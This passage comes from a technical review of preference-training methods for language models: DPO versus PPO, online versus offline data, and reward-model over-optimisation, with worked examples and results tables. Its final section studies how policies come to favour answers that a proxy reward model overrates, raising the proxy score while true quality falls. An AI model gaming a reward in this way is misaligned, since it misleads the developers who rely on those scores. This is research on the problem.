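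Σ n(y, y′) · KL(P*(y preferred to y′) ‖ P_r(y preferred to y′)),

where n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares those two answers, P* is the true chance that people prefer the first, and P_r is the chance that r predicts. The counts matter because no available r fits every comparison, so DPO fits the common ones best. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth lies outside the set it can choose from.

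Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Their proof covers large values of β, but the same thing happens at β = 1:

| Training | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
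| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| PPO with an accurate reward model | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

People prefer A to C 73% of the time, and DPO can match this only by raising θ to about 1, which also lowers the probability of B, the best answer. The policy ends up worse than the reference model, even with accurate labels and perfect optimisation. PPO searches the same one-parameter family for the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty. If the reward model is accurate, the average reward can't fall below its starting value.

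The reference model in this example gives every answer a probability of one third, so the global coverage condition holds with C = 3. Good coverage is therefore not enough to make DPO safe when the policy is too limited.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset. A penalty keeps the offsets from changing which policy is best. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gain is surprisingly large, since Ivison and colleagues found that preference training barely changed scores for factual knowledge. Gopalan and colleagues didn't include PPO in the comparison, so it can't show how much of DPO's disadvantage against PPO comes from misspecification.

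The reward model can also be too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse the combinations, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Both methods reach it | DPO does at least as well |
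| **Policy cannot** | PPO does at least as well | Either can win |

In the top right cell, PPO optimises a distorted reward, while DPO fits the labels directly. In the bottom left cell, PPO finds the best policy the network can represent, but DPO may not, as in the example with A, B and C. Sampling fresh pairs doesn't necessarily make DPO find that policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate PPO's objective. In the bottom right cell, if the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, PPO and offline DPO do equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

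Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2-large, using a public harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. PPO-style training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which they attributed to how weak the reward model was. GPT-2-large has only 774 million parameters, and freezing half its layers only crudely imitates the limits of a much larger model, but the results suggest that the theory applies outside toy examples.

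### Why the policy has the harder target

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too limited when the two are the same size. A reward model only has to score complete answers. A policy has to choose each token in light of everything that may follow it, so its target at each token is a quantity called q*. At the last token, q* is the reward of the finished answer. Before that, it depends on the tokens the reference model might write next:

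q*(token) = β · log E[exp(q*(next token) / β)].

Suppose an answer needs one more token after the current one, and the reference model assigns probability 0.5 to a good ending with a reward of 1 and 0.5 to a bad ending with a reward of 0. At β = 1, the current token's q* is log(0.5e + 0.5), or 0.62. If the probability of the good ending were only 0.1, q* would be log(0.1e + 0.9), or 0.16. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the policy's target differs because it also depends on the reference model's probabilities.

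This can make DPO need more labels, even when both models are large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, in which the model describes tokens by d features but only k of them affect the reward of the first token. A reward model can take advantage of this sparsity. With n labelled pairs, the average squared error in its reward gaps can be as low as the order of

k · log d / n, compared with d / n for DPO.

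With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 10 matter, k · log d is about 69, so DPO's error would be roughly 14 times larger if the constants were equal. DPO can't exploit this sparsity because its target for the first token includes the value of the tokens that may follow, which can depend on all 1,000 features.

The lower error requires a hard-to-compute estimator that considers only rewards with at most k relevant features. For a more practical estimator, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error is at most of order √(k · log d / n). This is below d/n only when n is smaller than about d² / (k · log d), but their proof that DPO's error can't be lower than about d/n requires n to be at least about d². The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator. The proof also covers only two-token answers. In their GPT-2 experiments, which used 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, an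 ordinary reward model did outperform DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation uses a similar idea. They think a function that judges summaries well is simpler than a policy that writes them well, and that neural networks can learn simpler functions from fewer examples. The first stage therefore finds a fairly simple reward model, and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for such a model. Offline DPO has to search among all policies using the same data. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage route is equivalent to maximum-likelihood training restricted to this smaller set of policies, provided the second stage loses nothing.

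Their experiments used Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation task and nearly met the conditions of their equivalence theorem. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and were trained on the same human labels, and the reward model added only one linear layer. Both routes used DPO as the optimiser, with the same settings and number of gradient steps. In the online route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed the preference pair.

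Online DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the training data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. These experiments didn't use PPO, so the results concern the value of a reward model and fresh samples, not of PPO's update.

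The team then tested several rival explanations:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online methods stay closer to the reference model | Used the same regularisation for both routes | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripled the online training set with more prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Drew all answers from the SFT model and had GPT-4o label them | Online training still improved the DPO policy |
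| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | Compared how well each model ranked new answers | They did, but they were also better on familiar kinds of answer |

The first result doesn't rule out coverage as a contributing cause, and Swamy and colleagues accept that it probably is one. But they point out that in other studies, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh samples, hasn't fully closed the gap. The last result doesn't explain why a separate reward model should be better even on familiar data. Swamy and colleagues also reject, on theoretical grounds, the idea that fresh samples are useful in themselves. Besides the data-processing argument, they note that one could in principle compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling.

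To check that judging summaries really is easier, they used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Then they tried to remove the difference in difficulty in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens to plan, writing should be about as easy to learn as judging. GPT-4o supplied the answers and labels. Online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
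- **Word overlap as the reward.** ROUGE-L measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the new one. To judge by this rule, a model effectively has to know the reference summary, and a model that knows it can simply write it out. Online training brought no improvement, although an extra pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its ceiling.

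Both results fit the prediction, and the team deserves credit for testing cases where their explanation could have failed. But the tests changed more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing, and another explanation could account for at least one of the results.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that DPO's implicit reward often ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model, but dispute that this is because the policy must also learn to write good answers. An implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model, so a policy can learn to rank answers correctly while hardly ever writing a correct one. They prove that it can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor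 of at most exp(δ/β). For a margin of 1 at β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy could rank answers perfectly and still produce a correct one only about once in 45 million attempts.

One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the same policy produced no valid routes.

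Razin and colleagues instead attribute the usual difference to how strongly implicit rewards depend on wording. A separate reward model scores a summary of the whole answer held in the network's internal state, while an implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one answer may therefore leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. In tests on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards did worse than separate reward models when answers were paraphrased or translated, but as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

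This weakens Swamy and colleagues' account of why reward models rank answers better, because a task with a large difference between judging and writing should have put the implicit reward at a disadvantage. It doesn't directly test their claim about trained policies, since Razin and colleagues didn't compare online with offline training on this task. The wording explanation also fits the ROUGE-L result, because a model that relies on particular words should lose little when the reward counts matching words.

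Swamy and colleagues' explanation would be doubtful if online training repeatedly beat well-tuned offline DPO on tasks where judging was no easier than writing. It also predicts that the gap should disappear with enough labels, so a gap that remained after more labels had stopped improving offline DPO would count against it. The gap stayed constant in their own data, but this doesn't settle the question because they think closing it on summarisation would take far more labels than they had.

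A fair test of this explanation needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the outcome. Researchers could first find the smallest reward model and the smallest policy that perform well on each of several tasks, then predict that online training will help more where the reward model can be far smaller than the policy. If it helped just as much where the two sizes were similar, the explanation would be wrong.

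## What head-to-head experiments credit to the algorithm and to fresh samples

PPO uses a different loss from offline DPO, trains the policy on answers it has just generated instead of a fixed set, and scores those answers with a reward model instead of relying on the original labellers. Two well-known comparisons from 2024 changed all three at once and found that PPO performed better. Experiments from 2025 that changed fewer things at a time suggest that most of the gain comes from the fresh answers, at least for models that already write fairly good ones.

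### DPO and PPO on the same labels

Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, separately with DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets. DPO used the pairs directly. For PPO, they trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs, and the policy then generated new answers to the dataset's prompts. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and chose settings for both methods in pilot runs. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's.

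| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average of all six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
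| Mean | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, and the mean difference of 0.7 points is statistically significant but small. DPO's average ranged from 54.7 with Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, a difference nine times as large as the mean difference between the algorithms.

PPO's safety gain over DPO comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. Training on its votes with DPO lowered the SFT model's safety score by 24 points, while PPO lowered it by 12 and kept most of the gain in instruction following. On the other four datasets, PPO was very slightly less safe than DPO on average. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's loss in truthfulness relative to DPO. PPO scored higher than DPO in coding on every dataset, mostly because it avoided damage that DPO caused. For example, the SFT model scored 45.1 on coding, and after training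 on Nectar, the DPO model scored 39.0 and the PPO model 45.6.

PPO-trained models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain the gain in that category. A repeat with Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback gave an average of 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite order, but the results table is clear.)

### What a bigger reward model buys

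A PPO developer can also try to improve the reward model. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. They tested each on RewardBench and by best-of-16 selection, in which the SFT model generates 16 answers and the reward model picks one. They then used each reward model for PPO.

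| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 53 to 58, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on the mixed data improved its RewardBench score by almost 19 points but made the resulting policy slightly worse. Ranking the four reward models by best-of-16 correctly placed the one that trained the best policy first, but put the other three in the wrong order.

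PPO can also train on unlabelled prompts. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the prompts from GSM8K's training set, the policy reached 62% on GSM8K, compared with 46% for the SFT model. DPO would have needed labelled answers to those prompts. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix didn't help overall. On Llama 3 8B with the larger reward model, it cut the average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

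### Why PPO's lead was larger in code

Xu and colleagues reported a wider gap between PPO and DPO when they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and judged the rest ties.

They also tried iterative DPO, with a reward model labelling each round's new answers. Against this version, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%. A separate reward model that the team kept for evaluation gave the SFT model 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. On that measure, new answers and a reward model closed almost two-thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO without PPO's loss. (Iterative DPO also matched PPO on safety, though not on helpfulness, in the team's runs on a safety dataset.)

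The coding results are much more lopsided. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, and at most ten are submitted, chosen by running all 1,000 on the public tests. A problem counts as solved if any submitted program passes the hidden tests. APPS counts a problem as solved if any of five programs passes.

| Training of CodeLlama-34B | CodeContests | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
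|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 0.0% | – | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 22.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

DPO's score of zero is weak evidence against its loss function, because the DPO and PPO runs differed in their data as well as their algorithm. The DPO model trained on correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, and after one pass it wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO trained on programs its own policy wrote, with a reward for passing the tests.

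The iterative DPO result is harder to dismiss. On APPS, the model wrote five programs for each problem and the test cases labelled them, so the labels were nearly perfect, yet the trained model still did worse than SFT at every level of difficulty. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO fails on demanding tasks, but there are two reasons for caution. When none of the five programs passed, the team used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, so on the hardest problems half of each pair was still off-policy. The team had also tuned PPO heavily, and without that tuning it did far worse than iterative DPO on introductory problems.

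### The same loss with fresher answers

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta came closer to isolating the effect of fresh answers. All their runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and on chat prompts the same reward model scored the answers in every run. The offline DPO run used the starting model's own answers, so it differed from the online run mainly in that the model generating the answers was never updated.

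The chat runs used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and lasted 1,500 updates. The team tested the trained models on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers and a statistical correction removes the effect of length. Two versions of GPT-4 served as judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
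|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The paper's own table appears to have two column headings swapped. The order here agrees with a second table that repeats some of the results.)

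Switching from offline DPO to online DPO, which uses the same loss but trains on fresh answers, raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 30 points with the older judge and by 23 with GPT-4o. Replacing the DPO loss with GRPO, still with fresh answers, lowered the win rate by 8 and 4 points, respectively. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, however, GRPO scored 4 points higher than online DPO. The ranking of the two losses therefore depends on the test and the judge, but every method with fresh answers beat offline DPO in all four sets of scores.

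Mathematics gave the same pattern without an LLM judge. In separate runs, a program checked the answers both in training and in testing.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
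| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

The last three rows are too close to separate, because the standard errors on Math500 are a little over one point. The team also tried changing the DPO loss to use every available pair of correct and incorrect answers, and then adding GRPO's loss to it. Neither change made a substantial difference.

These results indicate that DPO can learn from answers that a program has checked, so Xu and colleagues' coding failure on APPS may be due to how they built the pairs or how rarely they refreshed them. However, programming is a different task, and their models were up to four times larger.

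The study's comparison doesn't cover PPO in full because GRPO has no value model, and all the results come from one starting model. The chat runs went through their 1,000 prompts almost 50 times. A larger set of prompts might have helped offline DPO more than the other methods, because its answers had no other source of variety. However, the team kept the best checkpoint from each run, which protects offline DPO's results from late overfitting.

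### When a model's own answers make poor training data

The quality of fresh answers depends on the model that writes them. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO in two rounds. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback, which contains answers written by other models, or from the policy itself. PairRM, a public model for ranking answers, labelled both kinds. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

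| Answers in round one | Answers in round two | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 did best with its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr, starting from an SFT-only version, gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback in the first round but only 5.6 from its own answers. After a round on UltraFeedback, its own answers added 12.5 points, while more training on UltraFeedback added 3.0. Phi-2 never benefited from its own answers in the first round, but its scores changed so little that some of the differences may be noise. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B also did better with UltraFeedback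 in every comparison.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so both answers in a pair it generates are usually poor, and it needs varied answers from other sources. Once it writes reasonably well, it learns more from high-quality answers close to its own best.

To separate the effect of answer quality from the effect of using the model's own answers, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama's answers added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own. In the second, they added 8.6, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback's and 12.5 for Zephyr's own. Quality therefore seems to explain a good part of the second-round benefit of Zephyr's own answers. It might explain all of it, because without the length correction, the second-round models trained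 on Llama's answers and on Zephyr's own tie at about 37%.

The paper offers a simple test for deciding which data to train on. For each prompt, PairRM compares two of the policy's answers with two from the dataset, which gives four comparisons. If the policy wins more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the developer should train on its answers. Llama 3 won 62% at the start, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr won 66%. The test was clearly wrong in one case. Zephyr won 58% after a round of training on its own answers, but UltraFeedback still helped it more in the next round.

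These findings are compatible with those of Lanchantin and colleagues, whose starting model resembled Llama 3 here because it had already been through Meta's full training. A team starting from a weaker SFT model would be wise to train on good outside answers first and switch to its own model's answers later.

### Closing the gap without fresh answers

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compared offline and online training of Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO, KTO and GRPO. Every run used the same prompts and the same number of examples. The offline answers came from other models, the online answers came from the policy, and the reward model ArmoRM scored both. For all three losses, including GRPO's, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with online training as with offline training. The paper also cites earlier work in which PPO's loss performed about as well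 as DPO's when both trained on fixed data.

The paper then removes the gap by changing the offline runs in two ways:

- **A moving reference model.** Every few updates, the reference model becomes a copy of the policy from one step earlier.
- **Earlier clipping.** If the policy's probability for a token is less than 0.22 times or more than 4.48 times the reference model's, the loss uses the limit instead, and the token contributes no gradient.

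Both changes come from a theory about how people misjudge probabilities, but they can work even if the theory is wrong. With them, all three losses matched their online versions while training on the old, fixed answers. Most of the improvement came from the moving reference model, which makes a large difference to DPO in particular. If the reference model is only one step behind the policy, the log-ratios stay close to zero, so every pair keeps a gradient weight near 0.5 and the pull back to the starting model disappears. The policy can then move much further, which may be why updating the reference model often also made training less stable.

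Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the answers in some of their runs, while in offline DPO it stayed fixed. Part of the gain credited to fresh answers may therefore come from updating the reference model.

The fixed answers also have to be suitable. When Liu and colleagues trained only on the quarter of the data to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability, the results were significantly worse. They don't claim that their method works on every dataset, though the improvement persisted in a 27-billion-parameter model.

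On mathematics, they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with GRPO, sampling answers only once every 64 updates, in batches 64 times as large. On this schedule, ordinary GRPO did significantly worse than it did with fresh samples at every step, while the modified version matched the fresh-sample accuracy of 59.3%. Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online DPO worked on mathematics with answers up to 100 updates old without the clipping, but it too risked collapse when the reference model stayed fixed.

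### What the extra performance costs

In Liu and colleagues' chat experiments, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO. The modified offline version took about twice as long as the ordinary one, so it matched online training's win rate in less than a sixth of the time. The exact ratios depend on hardware and software, but the difference should be large when sampling takes up most of the time.

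The other comparisons give less information about computation and running time. Ivison and colleagues say that PPO needed significantly more computation than DPO but didn't measure how much. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generating answers in their single-task runs. They expect semi-online training to save time but report no running times.

Comparing methods on equal numbers of examples favours online methods if computation is the main constraint. In the time one online run takes, a developer might instead do several offline runs with different settings, or train on a much larger set of answers scored in advance. If human labels are the main expense, it is fairer to give each method the same number of labels, as Ivison and colleagues did.

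### An experiment that would separate the causes

LLM judges scored most of the chat comparisons, and their preferences may overlap with those of the reward models used in training. Their scores can also mislead about overall ability. With GPT-4o as the judge, Lanchantin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval after online DPO on chat prompts, well above the 43.5 of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but the same training lowered its Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. The advantage of fresh answers doesn't depend only on LLM judges, because it also appeared on mathematics, though it was about 5 points there, compared with 20 or 30 on chat.

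Four runs from the same SFT model would divide the credit more cleanly:

| Run | Loss | Answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO | Fixed, from the SFT model | People |
| 2 | DPO | The same fixed answers | A reward model trained on the labels in run 1 |
| 3 | DPO | Fresh at every update | The same reward model |
| 4 | PPO | Fresh at every update | The same reward model |

Each run changes one thing from the run before: first the scorer, then the answers, then the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues in effect changed all three at once, and their first run used other models' answers. Lanchantin and colleagues tested the last two changes, with GRPO in place of PPO. The scorer change needs its own test because it may have a real effect. In the *RLTHF* experiments, letting a reward model correct the human labels improved DPO on dialogue without any new answers.

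Every run would have to treat the reference model the same way, either keeping it fixed or updating it on the same schedule. A fifth run with PPO's loss on the fixed answers would show whether the algorithm matters more when the data are fresh. The whole set should be repeated from a weaker starting model, given what happened with Zephyr. People who had not labelled the training data could compare the chat answers, and programs could check the mathematics and code. Every method should get the same tuning budget, with far more runs than the five in Li's comparison of DPO variants, because differences as small as PPO's 0.7-point average lead are easy to miss.

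## How each method goes wrong when pushed too far

A reward model only estimates what people prefer. Training a policy against it favours answers that score highly, either because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. As optimisation against the reward model increases, overrated answers make up more of what the policy writes. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising while real quality falls. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward is also an estimate, and DPO runs show much the same pattern.

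### How training finds the overrated answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with three possible answers. The reference model writes each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a rare third answer 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward model gives quality a weight of 0.6 and an irrelevant feature a weight of 0.4. Suppose only the rare answer has that feature, at a strength of 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

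This reward model would still look good in testing. If a developer sampled pairs from the reference model, it would correctly rank 92% of those with two different answers. The closed-form solution to the shared objective shows what happens as β shrinks:

| Policy | KL from reference | Probability of rare answer | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
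| β = 0.1 | 0.32 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.81 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At β = 0.1, the policy changes mainly by shifting from the second answer to the first, which improves quality. Lowering β to 0.02 makes the policy write mostly the rare answer, and quality falls far below where it started.

Some errors in a reward model don't make true reward decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every reward leaves all the rankings intact. Random noise does limited harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise, where the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, true reward rises half as much as the proxy but never falls.

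Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. In a typical case, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn to prefer longer answers even past the point where they stop being better. Gao and colleagues think failures of this kind caused most of the declines they measured.

### The curve Gao and colleagues measured

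Measuring the decline precisely would take many human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter one. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran PPO against each proxy without a KL penalty and tracked the gold score. They also used each proxy for best-of-n selection, which picks the answer the proxy scores highest out of n.

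Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold reward R with two formulas:

PPO: R = d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

The coefficient a governs the early rise and b the later fall. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, PPO's gold reward peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20 and returns to zero at about 148. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000.

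With larger proxy reward models, the gold score fell more slowly under PPO. More comparison labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods.

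The experiment's curves leave out any error from differences between the labels people give and what they actually want, because the gold model defined what counted as good.

### Tests on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their theoretical model, M comparisons and a KL budget of K allow a gain in true reward of at most

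σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further movement adds nothing to the possible gain and risks over-optimisation. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that limit on K from 7.1 to 13.3 and the largest possible gain by only 37%.

In their experiments, the peak gold reward did follow the square root of log M closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns to more labels. The team selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the same KL budgets may not apply to PPO.

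*APLOT* (2025) also used selection. Its proxies were built on Llama 3.1 8B, and its gold model had 27 billion parameters. With several standard reward models, the gold score levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 19 answers. With the paper's own reward model, the gold score kept rising throughout the range.

Two papers from 2026 found the decline while training policies by reinforcement learning:

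- **Medical and scientific questions.** In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written marking criteria. On a hard medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.
- **Legal reasoning.** *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model with GRPO and tested it on 320 held-out questions. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes.

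The legal model never visibly improved. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a developer watching it would have seen little cause for alarm. However, GRPO software often logs an average per token, so the divergence for a whole answer may be much larger.

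### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant whose loss reaches zero once the margin is 1. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

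With all three methods, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the fit doesn't show that DPO and PPO decline for the same reason.

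The cause probably differs in part, because offline DPO never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar answers. Rafailov and colleagues blame DPO's loss for putting too little constraint on answers missing from the data, the same weakness as in Xu and colleagues' counterexample. Contradictory labels can create the same problem. If one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal log-ratios. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that almost always writes an unlabelled answer C. In a toy task with a single labelled pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

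### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO can also make the chosen answer less likely. At β = 0.1, log-ratios of −5 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected one give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, the same as +2 and −3 did in the earlier example. But at −5, the policy is only 1/148 as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer, and the loss doesn't restrict where the lost probability goes.

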